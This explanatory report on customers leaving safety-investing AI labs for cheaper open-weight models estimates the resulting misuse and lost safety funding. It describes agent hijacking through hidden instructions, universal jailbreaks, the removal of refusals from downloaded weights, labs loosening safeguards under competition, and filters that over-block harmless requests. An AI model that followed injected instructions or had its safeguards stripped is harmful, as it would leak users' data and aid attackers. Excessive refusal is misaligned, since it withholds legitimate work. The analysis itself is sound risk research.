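# Misuse and lost safety funding when customers leave safety-investing AI labs

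## Why customers are moving to cheaper AI providers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and some other developers of advanced AI spend money on making their systems safer. This money funds alignment research, which studies how to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend; evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities and behavior; and safeguards, which keep systems from fulfilling harmful requests. A safety-investing lab is a developer that spends substantially on this work. Labs fit this description to different degrees, and fitting it doesn't guarantee that a lab's products are safe.

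During 2026 many businesses moved part of their AI work from safety-investing labs to cheaper models, most visibly Chinese ones. This could cause harm by sending dangerous requests to models with weaker safeguards and by leaving the labs with less money for safety work. How serious these risks are depends on how much work has moved, what kind of work it was, and how much the labs used to earn from it.

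### How businesses buy AI

Most businesses rent AI models rather than build them. Their software sends text to a model through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back. They pay by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. Sellers set prices per million tokens and charge less for input (what the customer sends) than for output (what the model writes). Prices vary widely. In July, one interviewee told Fortune (2026) that the choice was between "a handful of cents" per million output tokens and $30, $40 or $50. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai priced its new model GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens (Fortune, 2026).

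Such differences matter more with agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps, than they did when people typed questions into chat windows. This is because an agent typically sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from dozens of companies through one API, the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens in October 2026, compared with about 3,500 for a person's, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents sent 79% of the marketplace's tokens in November, up from 19% in December 2025.

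A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine what it writes. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their leading models, so customers can use those models only on the lab's terms. Open-weight models have published weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, including versions of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Publishing the weights helps keep these models cheap because any hosting company can offer them, and the hosts compete on price. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 78 to 131 in a year.

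An endpoint is where a model receives requests, which can be the developer's own service, another company's hosting service, or the user's own machines. Running a large model on one's own machines is expensive. Kimi K3, for example, needs at least eight servers with eight graphics processors each, according to NeuronFeed. Quartz (2026) noted that customers who don't want to send data to China can also go through an intermediary. A company may therefore rely heavily on a Chinese model without sending requests or money to its developer.

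Few customers have to pick one model for everything. Routing software can send each task to a suitable model. A routine email might go to a cheap model, and a difficult bug in a large program to an expensive one. According to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, companies such as Kong sell tools that let businesses send work to the cheapest acceptable model, and developers on OpenRouter can switch models without rewriting their software. An entrepreneur quoted in Arab News' *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* (2025) said customers return to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for cutting-edge abilities, "but most applications don't need that."

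By mid-2026, cheaper models were acceptable for many more tasks. In July, Quartz quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who put Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. On one prominent test of AI agents, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at about a fifth of the price.

### The size of the shift

The most widely quoted figures come from a July 2026 CNBC report on American companies' use of OpenRouter. According to Quartz's summary of the report, Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of tokens in the first half of 2025. From February 8, 2026, their share of US companies' tokens exceeded 30% every week and peaked at 46%. Justin Summerville, an OpenRouter analyst, said open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

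Other counts from the same month are higher. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60% and an estimate of 63% for the first week of July from the financial site GuruFocus. CNBC's peak may predate that week, or the outlets may have classified companies and models differently. The share has clearly risen, but its level is uncertain by ten points or more.

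Figures from the autumn cover all of OpenRouter's customers, not only American companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the marketplace processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, and that the six Chinese models among its nine most used accounted for 111 trillion of them, or 53%. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine. By OpenRouter's own count, open-weight models from any country rose from 31% of tokens in the week of December 1, 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026.

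Surveys with a broader base find a smaller change. Ramp tracks its business customers' spending. Among those that pay for AI, the share paying for a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, Fortune reported. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that open models made up 19% of large organizations' usage, up from 11% a year before. Menlo is a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic, so its numbers call for some caution, particularly those favorable to Anthropic.

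### Lindy

The best-documented case is Lindy, a San Francisco startup of about 25 people that sells an AI assistant for email and calendars. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Anthropic was Lindy's largest expense, above payroll. In June 2026 Crivello announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which was "10x cheaper."

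Lindy's own engineering account is more modest. In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Škvorc wrote that Lindy moved "most" of the traffic it manages to DeepSeek v4 Flash, hosted by Atlas Cloud. That traffic had gone to Google's Gemini as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. DeepSeek reached 100% only of the traffic Lindy chose to move, and Sonnet still runs when a user asks for it or a task needs a stronger model. Costs fell by about 90% on the routes that moved.

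Lindy's engineers could easily change the model's name in the software, but finding out whether customers would accept the change took much longer. They replayed real tasks through several candidates and found that the same model could score differently depending on which company hosted it, perhaps because some hosts ran compressed versions. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, passed these tests but failed with real users, one of whom felt that the assistant had undergone brain surgery overnight. With DeepSeek, the engineers adjusted the prompts, started with a small percentage of users, and expanded only while people kept using the product. Škvorc lists checks on quality, cost and retention, but none on how the new endpoint responds to harmful requests.

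Lindy seems to have switched from Claude to Deepseek because of price. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*, Crivello called the move "a matter of survival for the business" and would return if Anthropic charged less. Crivello has also argued for banning the Chinese models that Lindy uses, as the full title of The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate* states. Customers whose AI bills exceed their payroll may therefore join a shift even if they think it is bad for the world.

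### Why token shares mislead

OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated its July revenue at an annual rate of $140 million. If all of that came from the fee of about 5% that Sacra describes, customers were spending some $2.8 billion a year through the marketplace. Menlo puts enterprise spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, so OpenRouter would account for less than 2% of it. The comparison is rough because the two totals are defined differently, but no plausible correction would make OpenRouter's share large. Yicai Global pointed out that OpenRouter's data leave out the labs' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and companies' own servers. OpenRouter's customers are also hardly typical, since a marketplace with dozens of competing suppliers is meant for comparing prices and switching.

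Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in November but took nearly three-quarters of the spending. On average, a closed-model token therefore brought in roughly eight to ten times as much as an open-weight one. In Menlo's enterprise figures, open models similarly made up 19% of usage but 4% of spending.

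When customers route only routine work to cheaper models, a lab tends to lose a larger share of its tokens than of its revenue. Suppose a customer buys 10 billion tokens a month from a safety-investing lab. It spends $8,000 on 8 billion tokens for routine work, at $1 per million, and $20,000 on 2 billion tokens for hard work, at $10 per million. If it moves all the routine work to an open-weight model at $0.20 per million, the lab loses 80% of the tokens but 29% of the revenue. Lindy is probably closer to the opposite case, in which most of the revenue leaves, because routine work was what made Anthropic its largest expense. The revenue a lab loses therefore depends on which tasks customers move, and this can't be determined from token share alone.

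Closed models' traffic on OpenRouter grew even as their share dropped from 69% to 22%. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of December 1, 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Those shares imply that closed models' traffic grew about fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to about 55 trillion. Much of the open-weight traffic must be work that nobody had previously sent to a closed model, and some of it is work that nobody would have paid for at the old prices. Safety-investing labs did not lose this work, though they might have won some of it if there had been no cheap alternative.

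These counts miss other use of cheap models. In November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published findings from an investigation that uncovered such use. Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. Both companies said they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so a survey of payments to developers would miss them.

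The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports, from the committees' findings, that Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, and that this became public only after an outside developer recognized the base model. A programmer using Cursor could therefore have switched to a Chinese model without knowing it. These cases establish that large American companies have adopted Chinese models for real work, but not how much of that work an American lab used to do.

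### Lost revenue and slower growth

A lab can lose customers while its revenue grows. Menlo estimates that frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, took 50% of enterprise deployment spending in 2025 and 69% in 2026, while the total grew from $33 billion to $177 billion. The labs' revenue from this spending therefore rose from about $16.5 billion to about $122 billion. Even if Menlo's estimate is much too favorable to the labs, it doesn't suggest that their income is falling. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) reports that when the Financial Times covered customers' cost-cutting in June, the concern was for the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI.

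A lab can lose revenue to cheaper providers even while its total revenue grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab earns $10 billion this year and would have earned $30 billion next year, but customers turn to cheaper models and it earns $25 billion. Its revenue has grown by 150%, but it has $5 billion less than it would have had. The argument about safety funding concerns this $5 billion, which nobody can observe directly because it depends on what would have happened if customers had not switched. The lab may hire more slowly than it had planned, but it does not have to lay anyone off, whereas a lab whose revenue falls may have to cut work already under way.

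Competition also reduces what the labs earn from customers who stay. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, and that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its top model. After an 80% cut, a lab must sell five times as many of the model's tokens to bring in the same revenue. So far, growth in volume has more than made up for falling prices on OpenRouter, where the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November while spending grew more than eightfold. Since early October, though, weekly spending has not kept pace with the growth in tokens.

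Cheap models come from American companies as well as Chinese ones. In early December 2026 the ten most used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and a free model from the chipmaker Nvidia. A cheap model can also be safe, since its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests and its host can add filters. Safety-investing labs differ in how much they spend and what they require before a release, and customers move between them. In Menlo's figures Google's share of enterprise API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%. A customer who moves from Google to Anthropic is still buying from a safety-investing lab, and one who switches from Anthropic's expensive model to its cheap one pays Anthropic less but still sends it the same requests.

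## The two kinds of harm defined and told apart

Some misuse of cheap AI models would happen even if no business ever left Anthropic or OpenAI, and labs drop safety projects for many reasons besides lost sales. Isolating the harm that comes from customers leaving requires comparing a world where customers move to cheaper providers, as many did in 2026, with one where the same customers keep buying from safety-investing labs. Anyone can download open-weight models in both worlds. The harm from the shift is how much worse the first world turns out.

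Usage-layer harm is the extra harm from sending requests to a less-guarded endpoint, one that refuses, filters, monitors or bans less than the endpoint the customer left. Funding-layer harm is the extra risk created when lost revenue reduces alignment, evaluation or safeguard work. One switch by a customer can cause both, but their sizes depend on different facts.

### Marginal risk

This kind of comparison comes from the debate over whether developers should publish model weights. Some researchers had warned that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that such information was already on the internet. They proposed assessing the marginal risk, which is the risk open models add beyond that from closed models, web search and other existing technology.

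Their method has six steps. An analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defenses. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models make things worse, asks how easily defenses could adapt, and states what is uncertain or assumed. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also found that marginal risk depends heavily on the type of misuse. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds no risk, but open image models had made it much easier for non-experts to create sexual images of specific people.

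The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge greater openness. Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still used this approach in November 2026. Z.ai, one of the developers whose cheap models are drawing customers away, wrote the framework with the AI safety organization Concordia AI.

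Marginal risk is always relative to a baseline, which Kapoor and colleagues allow to be hypothetical. The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the difference between a world with the weights and a world without them. To judge the effect of customers leaving, we instead compare two worlds that both have the weights and differ only in where the customers buy. These comparisons can give very different answers, because publishing a model might be dangerous even if it makes no difference which businesses later use it.

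*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains that each new model can look safe enough against a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems. The risk from customer losses is measured against a post-AI baseline, so finding that customers' departure adds little risk would not be evidence that total risk is low.

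*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing the difference in absolute amounts, because percentages don't show how common a harm is. If deaths from heart attacks and from shark attacks both rose by 5%, heart attacks would account for nearly all the extra deaths. Likewise, doubling a very rare kind of misuse could do less harm than slightly increasing a common one.

The world without the shift is hypothetical, so an analyst has to assume a reason why customers stay with the labs. If the reason is a government ban on the cheap models, hosting companies close and fraudsters also lose access, so much more changes than where honest businesses buy. If the reason is that the labs cut their prices, customers stay but pay less. The simplest assumption is that customers face the labs' actual prices and buy whatever they would have bought if they hadn't moved. Even then, the labs'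 loss is smaller than the customers' old bills, because some customers would have bought less. Lindy, whose chief executive called leaving Anthropic a matter of survival, might have had to cut its use of Claude or close.

Kapoor and colleagues covered only intentional misuse and excluded scenarios in which AI takes over. Funding-layer harm includes those scenarios because alignment research is meant to prevent them, so applying the method here extends it beyond its original use. Kapoor and colleagues also offered no way to weigh benefits against risks. The formulas below likewise leave out what customers gain from cheaper AI, such as the roughly 90% that Lindy saved on the work it moved.

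### A formula for usage-layer harm

Usage-layer harm = A × G × H

Displaced misuse is misuse attempted at a less-guarded endpoint that, without the customer shift, would have been attempted at a guarded one. A is the number of such attempts in a year. G, the safeguard gap, is the guarded endpoint's chance of stopping a given harmful request minus the less-guarded endpoint's chance. If the guarded endpoint stops 90% of such requests and the less-guarded one stops 40%, G is 0.5. H is the average harm done by an attempt that gets through, in deaths, dollars or some other unit.

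The formula comes from subtracting the harm without the shift from the harm with it. If the old endpoint stops a fraction *s* of attempts and the new one stops a smaller fraction *t*, the harm is A × (1 − *t*) × H with the shift and A × (1 − *s*) × H without it. The difference is A × (*s* − *t*) × H, where *s* − *t* is the safeguard gap.

Other researchers estimate risk in much the same way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the chance that it runs to completion and by the resulting harm. It then compares the result with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. For each type of attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without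 AI, and then adds up the differences. Separate calculations for each type are necessary here too, because a phishing email and help with a biological weapon differ enormously in H and may differ in G.

The short formula assumes that the number of attempts and the harm per success are the same in both worlds. Anterola and colleagues' general version lets both change, as they might in practice. A fraudster who pays a tenth as much per message may send more messages. The extra attempts would not have happened at the old endpoint, so each adds its full chance of getting through, 1 − *t*, rather than the gap. But if the cheaper model is less capable, an attempt that gets past its safeguards may do less damage.

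A is the term most likely to cause disagreement. If criminals could easily find the less-guarded endpoint anyway, the customer shift displaces very little misuse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar argument, that a lab can safely weaken its safeguards once a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. This argument works only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. So we can't assume that every criminal would have switched anyway, or that none would.

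### A formula for funding-layer harm

Funding-layer harm = R × P × S × N × K

This formula follows a lost dollar from the customer's bill to the research it would have paid for, and each term is a point where the effect can shrink or disappear. The formula doesn't come from a published risk model.

R is lost revenue: what the lab would have earned without the shift, minus what it does earn.

P is the pass-through, the fraction of each lost dollar of revenue that becomes a cut in the lab's spending. If investors or cash reserves cover the whole loss, P is zero.

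S is the safety share, the fraction of that spending cut that falls on safety work. It can differ from safety's share of the budget. Some of the cut is automatic, because a lab that handles fewer requests needs fewer chips to run its models, and that part doesn't reduce safety spending. Managers might protect safety work from the rest, or they might cut safety first because it brings in no sales.

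N is the fraction of the lost safety work that nobody else replaces. A government institute, a foundation or another lab might hire the same researchers or pay for the same project. If others replace all of the work, N is zero, although a project that moves may lose time.

K is the reduction in risk from a dollar of safety work, net of the effects of other spending that changes along with it. Risk here means the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, as in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A lab that loses revenue may also spend less on making its models more capable. If that spending was adding to risk, cutting it offsets some of the damage from losing safety work. For example, if a lab cuts nine dollars of other spending for each dollar of safety work, K has to include the effects of all ten dollars. K can be negative, in which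 case lost revenue reduces risk overall.

Tying every effect to safety spending is convenient, but if a lab fully protects its safety teams, S is zero and so is the formula's result. Cuts elsewhere in the lab may still raise or lower risk, and an analyst would have to estimate those effects separately.

Each formula multiplies its terms, so one term near zero makes the whole result small. A large safeguard gap causes no harm if no misuse moves elsewhere, and losing billions in revenue does no harm through lost safety funding if investors make up the difference. Comparing the two results requires a common unit, such as expected deaths.

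### Six customers

Suppose a bank switches from Claude to an open-weight model for summarizing loan documents. The bank wasn't asking for anything harmful, so the switch displaces no misuse and causes no usage-layer harm, however readily the new model would help a criminal. But Anthropic loses the bank's payments, so the switch can cause funding-layer harm if the later terms in the chain aren't zero. Most of the business traffic described so far is probably of this kind.

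A fraudster who writes scam messages with a safety-investing lab's model causes usage-layer harm by switching to another model because it is cheaper. The lab might have refused some of the requests or closed the account, and the new provider is less likely to do either. The lab also loses revenue, but one fraudster's bill is trivial. If the fraudster had instead moved because the lab closed the account, the customer shift would not be to blame, since the fraudster would have moved without it.

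An attacker who has always run downloaded weights on private machines contributes nothing to either harm. They never paid a lab, and they send the same requests to the same model whether or not customers leave Anthropic. They may be very dangerous, and would matter a great deal in deciding whether to publish the weights, but customers leaving doesn't add to that danger.

Attackers without their own machines are harder to classify. Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Attackers without those resources need a hosting company. If some hosts are in business only because ordinary companies moved to open models, that move gave these attackers a less-guarded endpoint they would not otherwise have had.

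Usage-layer harm doesn't require a malicious customer. An honest firm might give an AI agent access to its email and files, then move the agent to a cheaper model. An outsider could then send the firm a message containing hidden instructions, which the agent follows by forwarding confidential files. This is called agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares the model to a "confusable deputy," a trusted assistant that an attacker can trick into using its privileges for the attacker. The attacker has no account with the model's provider, so the provider could not prevent the attack by checking who its customers are.

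The relevant safeguard here is the model's resistance to instructions hidden in its data, not its willingness to refuse its user. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the less resistant ones, while the reverse was not true. A firm that moves to a less resistant model may therefore be exposed to attacks that criminals developed for the model it left.

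Cheaper models vary in how well they resist hijacking. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than leading American ones, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer open-weight model resisted every publicly available hijacking attack in its tests. If the firm's new model is as resistant as the old one, G is zero and the move causes no usage-layer harm of this kind, but the old lab still loses the firm's payments.

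Harm can also occur without an attacker. A health app's new model might give dangerous advice that the old one would have withheld. For such accidents, A has to be a count of risky conversations instead of misuse attempts. Williams and colleagues expect this harm to grow with the number of users, so it could matter even if every determined criminal already had access to the cheap model.

When a customer moves from one safety-investing lab to another, both harms depend on how the labs differ. The move causes no usage-layer harm if the new lab's safeguards are as good as the old lab's, and it prevents harm if they are better. The new lab can also spend part of the added revenue on safety, replacing some or all of what the old lab cuts. Risk might rise or fall slightly, depending on which lab spends more of the money on safety and which spends it better. If many customers moved from Google to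 Anthropic, the world could therefore be about as safe as before.

Finally, a customer might cancel and stop using AI. This causes no usage-layer harm, and it reduces misuse if some of the customer's requests were harmful. But the lab loses as much revenue as it would if the customer had switched to DeepSeek, and no other AI developer receives the money. Funding-layer harm therefore doesn't depend on how safe the customer's new provider is, except to the extent that the provider funds safety work itself.

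### When competition changes how a lab behaves

A lab under pressure from cheaper rivals might weaken its filters so that customers get fewer refusals, or release a model after less testing. Either could cause serious harm, but neither is displaced misuse or a budget cut. The people who exploit the weaker filters may already have been the lab's customers, and the lab may be spending as much on safety research as before.

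Some labs have reserved the right to respond to rivals in this way. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to judging their models' risk relative to competitors'. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, had a similar clause.

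These clauses depend on what rivals release, not on how many customers leave. Since the rival models exist in both worlds, some loosening might happen in both. Only the additional loosening caused by losing customers counts as an effect of the shift, and it needs its own estimate. Competition could also discourage loosening, since Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can help a lab attract customers and staff.

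Leaving this effect out can make the usage formula badly misleading. Suppose a lab responds to losing customers by weakening its safeguards until they are no better than its cheapest rival's. The safeguard gap measured at that point is zero, so the calculated harm is also zero, even though the customers who stayed now have weaker protection too. The gap has to be measured from the safeguards the lab would have kept if its customers had stayed.

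### How quickly each harm appears

Misuse can begin almost as soon as a customer switches labs. A fraudster can send the first scam request within minutes of changing endpoints, and an outsider can hijack a firm's agent on its first day with a new model. Cuts to safety research take longer to cause harm. A lab that earns less than it expected might first leave some research posts unfilled, and the effect appears only when the lab trains a model that needs the method those researchers would have developed, possibly years later. Cuts to safeguard work take effect sooner than cuts to research but later than misuse, because a lab with fewer people watching for abuse could start missing it within weeks.

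The two harms also differ in how easily people can reverse them. A firm can move its agent back to the old endpoint, and Lindy's chief executive has said the company would return to Anthropic if prices fell. Switching back prevents further usage-layer harm, but it doesn't recover stolen files or undo an attack. Research takes longer to recover after its budget is restored, because the lab has to rebuild teams and make up for lost time. If the lab needed the results before it released a particular model, the money may come too late. Somebody else may do the work in the meantime, in which case the harm may never happen.

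Both harms are also hard to observe. Displaced misuse has victims, but Tse and colleagues explain that developers of open-weight models can't monitor what people do with them or trace a case of misuse to its source. Funding-layer harm may leave even less evidence, since nobody can point to a discovery that a researcher would have made with the lost funding.

A × G × H gives the harm from a year of displaced misuse. Most of that harm occurs in the same year or soon after, but the consequences of a year of lost revenue may be spread over the next decade. A fair comparison therefore adds up all the harm that follows from the same year of customer losses, whenever it occurs. Counting only that year's incidents would make funding-layer harm look close to zero, however large it eventually became.

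## What protection is lost when use moves

The protection around an open-weight model differs between endpoints, even when the weights are the same. When a customer moves to such a model, the safeguard gap (G in the formula for usage-layer harm) therefore depends on where the model runs as well as which model the customer picks. It also depends on the request, because a model may refuse one kind of harmful request and readily fulfill another.

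### Four layers of protection

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Training changes the weights, so the refusals go wherever the weights go, until someone alters them.

Classifiers are usually smaller models that read each request before the main model gets it, or each answer before the user does, and block whatever looks dangerous. A developer can update a classifier without retraining the main model. Classifiers also block a lot of harmless text. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, gave several models 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a public test of potentially dangerous biology. Filters blocked 757 of the questions sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

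Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, and the provider can close an account that appears to belong to a criminal. Monitoring can also catch safety researchers. OpenAI revoked the auditor Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" two days after the biology questions began. The flag had not led OpenAI to withhold any answers, so the monitoring took effect only after the answers had gone out.

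Even so, bans can matter more than they seem to. If an endpoint blocks 90% of a fraudster's requests and each try is independent, a fraudster who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one request through. If the provider closes the account after the third blocked request, the chance falls to 27%. The fraudster can open another account, but that takes time and perhaps another stolen credit card. Tests that count how often a model answers isolated requests don't measure this effect.

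Identity checks restrict the riskiest abilities to customers who have proved who they are. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and the company first released it only to trusted defenders, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would similarly limit GLM-5.3 to selected security partners at first, and would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Identity checks on an open-weight model stop working once the weights are public, because anyone can then download them.

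### Which layers survive the move

For an open-weight model, the four layers depend on the endpoint as follows.

| Layer | Developer's own service | Another company's host | User's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Present if the host runs the official weights | Present at download, but the user can remove them |
| Classifiers | Present if the developer runs them | Only if the host adds them | Only if the user adds them |
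| Account monitoring and bans | The developer can do this | The host can do this, but the developer can't | None from outside |
| Identity checks | The developer can require them | The host can require them | None once the weights are public |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer permanently gives up when it publishes the weights. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but people who have the weights can often easily undo that training. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) reported finding about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had deliberately altered to remove their safeguards.

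Moving to a different endpoint can greatly reduce protection even if the model stays the same. Suppose trained refusals stop 60% of some kind of harmful request and classifiers stop three-quarters of the rest, for a total of 90%. If a customer moves to a host that runs the model without classifiers, the chance of stopping a request drops to 60%, so G is 0.3. With real safeguards the loss may be smaller, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model's refusals is more likely to get past the classifiers too.

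Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can patch it for every user. Z.ai can patch its own service and publish better weights, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

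A business that runs an open-weight model itself becomes the only party that can watch for misuse. Airbnb's guests, for example, can use its customized Qwen only through a support system that Airbnb designed, and Airbnb can see what they write and close their accounts. The people who control the machines, in Airbnb's case its own engineers, face the fewest safeguards against misuse. A criminal who rents a bare model from a lax host is in a similar position.

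Few tests compare endpoints directly. Agarwal ran Kimi K3 through the service of its developer, Moonshot, which had a filter, and through the hosting company Together, which ran the official weights without one. On a test that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that merely sound unsafe, Moonshot's service rejected 98% of the unsafe prompts and Together's rejected 86.5%, which would make G about 0.12 for these prompts. But Moonshot's service also rejected 70% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4% at Together, so an honest customer would have good reason to choose the host without the filter.

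This is one auditor's comparison of two services. Agarwal also left the model's step-by-step reasoning on at Moonshot and turned it off at Together, which may explain some of the difference. But Moonshot returned empty answers to most of the harmless prompts, which suggests a filter rather than a more cautious model.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested refusals in cybersecurity and biology. The results differ so much between types of request that an average would mean little.

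CAISI first sent models 30 single-message cyber requests, each with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose, such as sabotage or evading a company's defenses. It then repeated the requests using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so they might not have helped an attacker much even when they worked.

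CAISI next tested GLM-5.2 on 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, using no openly malicious wording. In each task, the model gets a flawed version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and has to build the most powerful program it can to exploit the flaw. GLM-5.2 could send up to 300 messages per task, and it never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when the request isn't overtly malicious. This result probably matters more than the refusals in the first test, because a competent attacker can leave malicious intent out of a request.

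CAISI tested the models on a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models tested, but it answered many more than the American models did, and in more detail.

The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Dual-use knowledge has both legitimate and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 is harsher than CAISI's, which may be because the two evaluations used different kinds of requests. The refusals CAISI recorded were mostly for requests with a stated malicious purpose. The two evaluations agree on exploit development, where the gap between a guarded Claude model and bare GLM-5.2 may be close to its maximum of 1.

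Filters that block misuse also block legitimate work. Security teams write exploits to find out which flaws to fix first, and they have to get those requests past filters meant to stop criminals. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models breached its systems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said the case for open models as a defense is overstated, because attackers can change tactics in a week and a hospital needs longer to adapt.

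CAISI's comparison fits a customer who moves from Claude to GLM-5.2 on private servers, or on a host that adds no filters. CAISI queried the American models through cloud services with their classifiers switched on, as the public gets them, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding any filters. It did not test Z.ai's service or any other host, and it warned that results there might differ, especially on safeguards. The gap in protection could be smaller for a customer who moves to Z.ai's own service, if Z.ai screens requests.

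The measured gap understates the protection lost when someone is willing to alter the weights. CAISI tested the model with its refusals intact and described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. A determined attacker running the model on private machines can reduce the chance that a request is stopped to about zero, however often the model refused in the test. Whether the customers who leave include such attackers is a separate question.

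A compliant answer may also fail to help an attacker. CAISI's graders checked whether the biology answers were responsive and detailed, but not whether they were correct, so a model that confidently gives the wrong procedure counts as compliant. A 50-point gap in compliance could therefore mean a much smaller gap in successful attacks. That difference belongs in H, the average harm per attempt that gets through.

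### From a uniform gap to an uneven one

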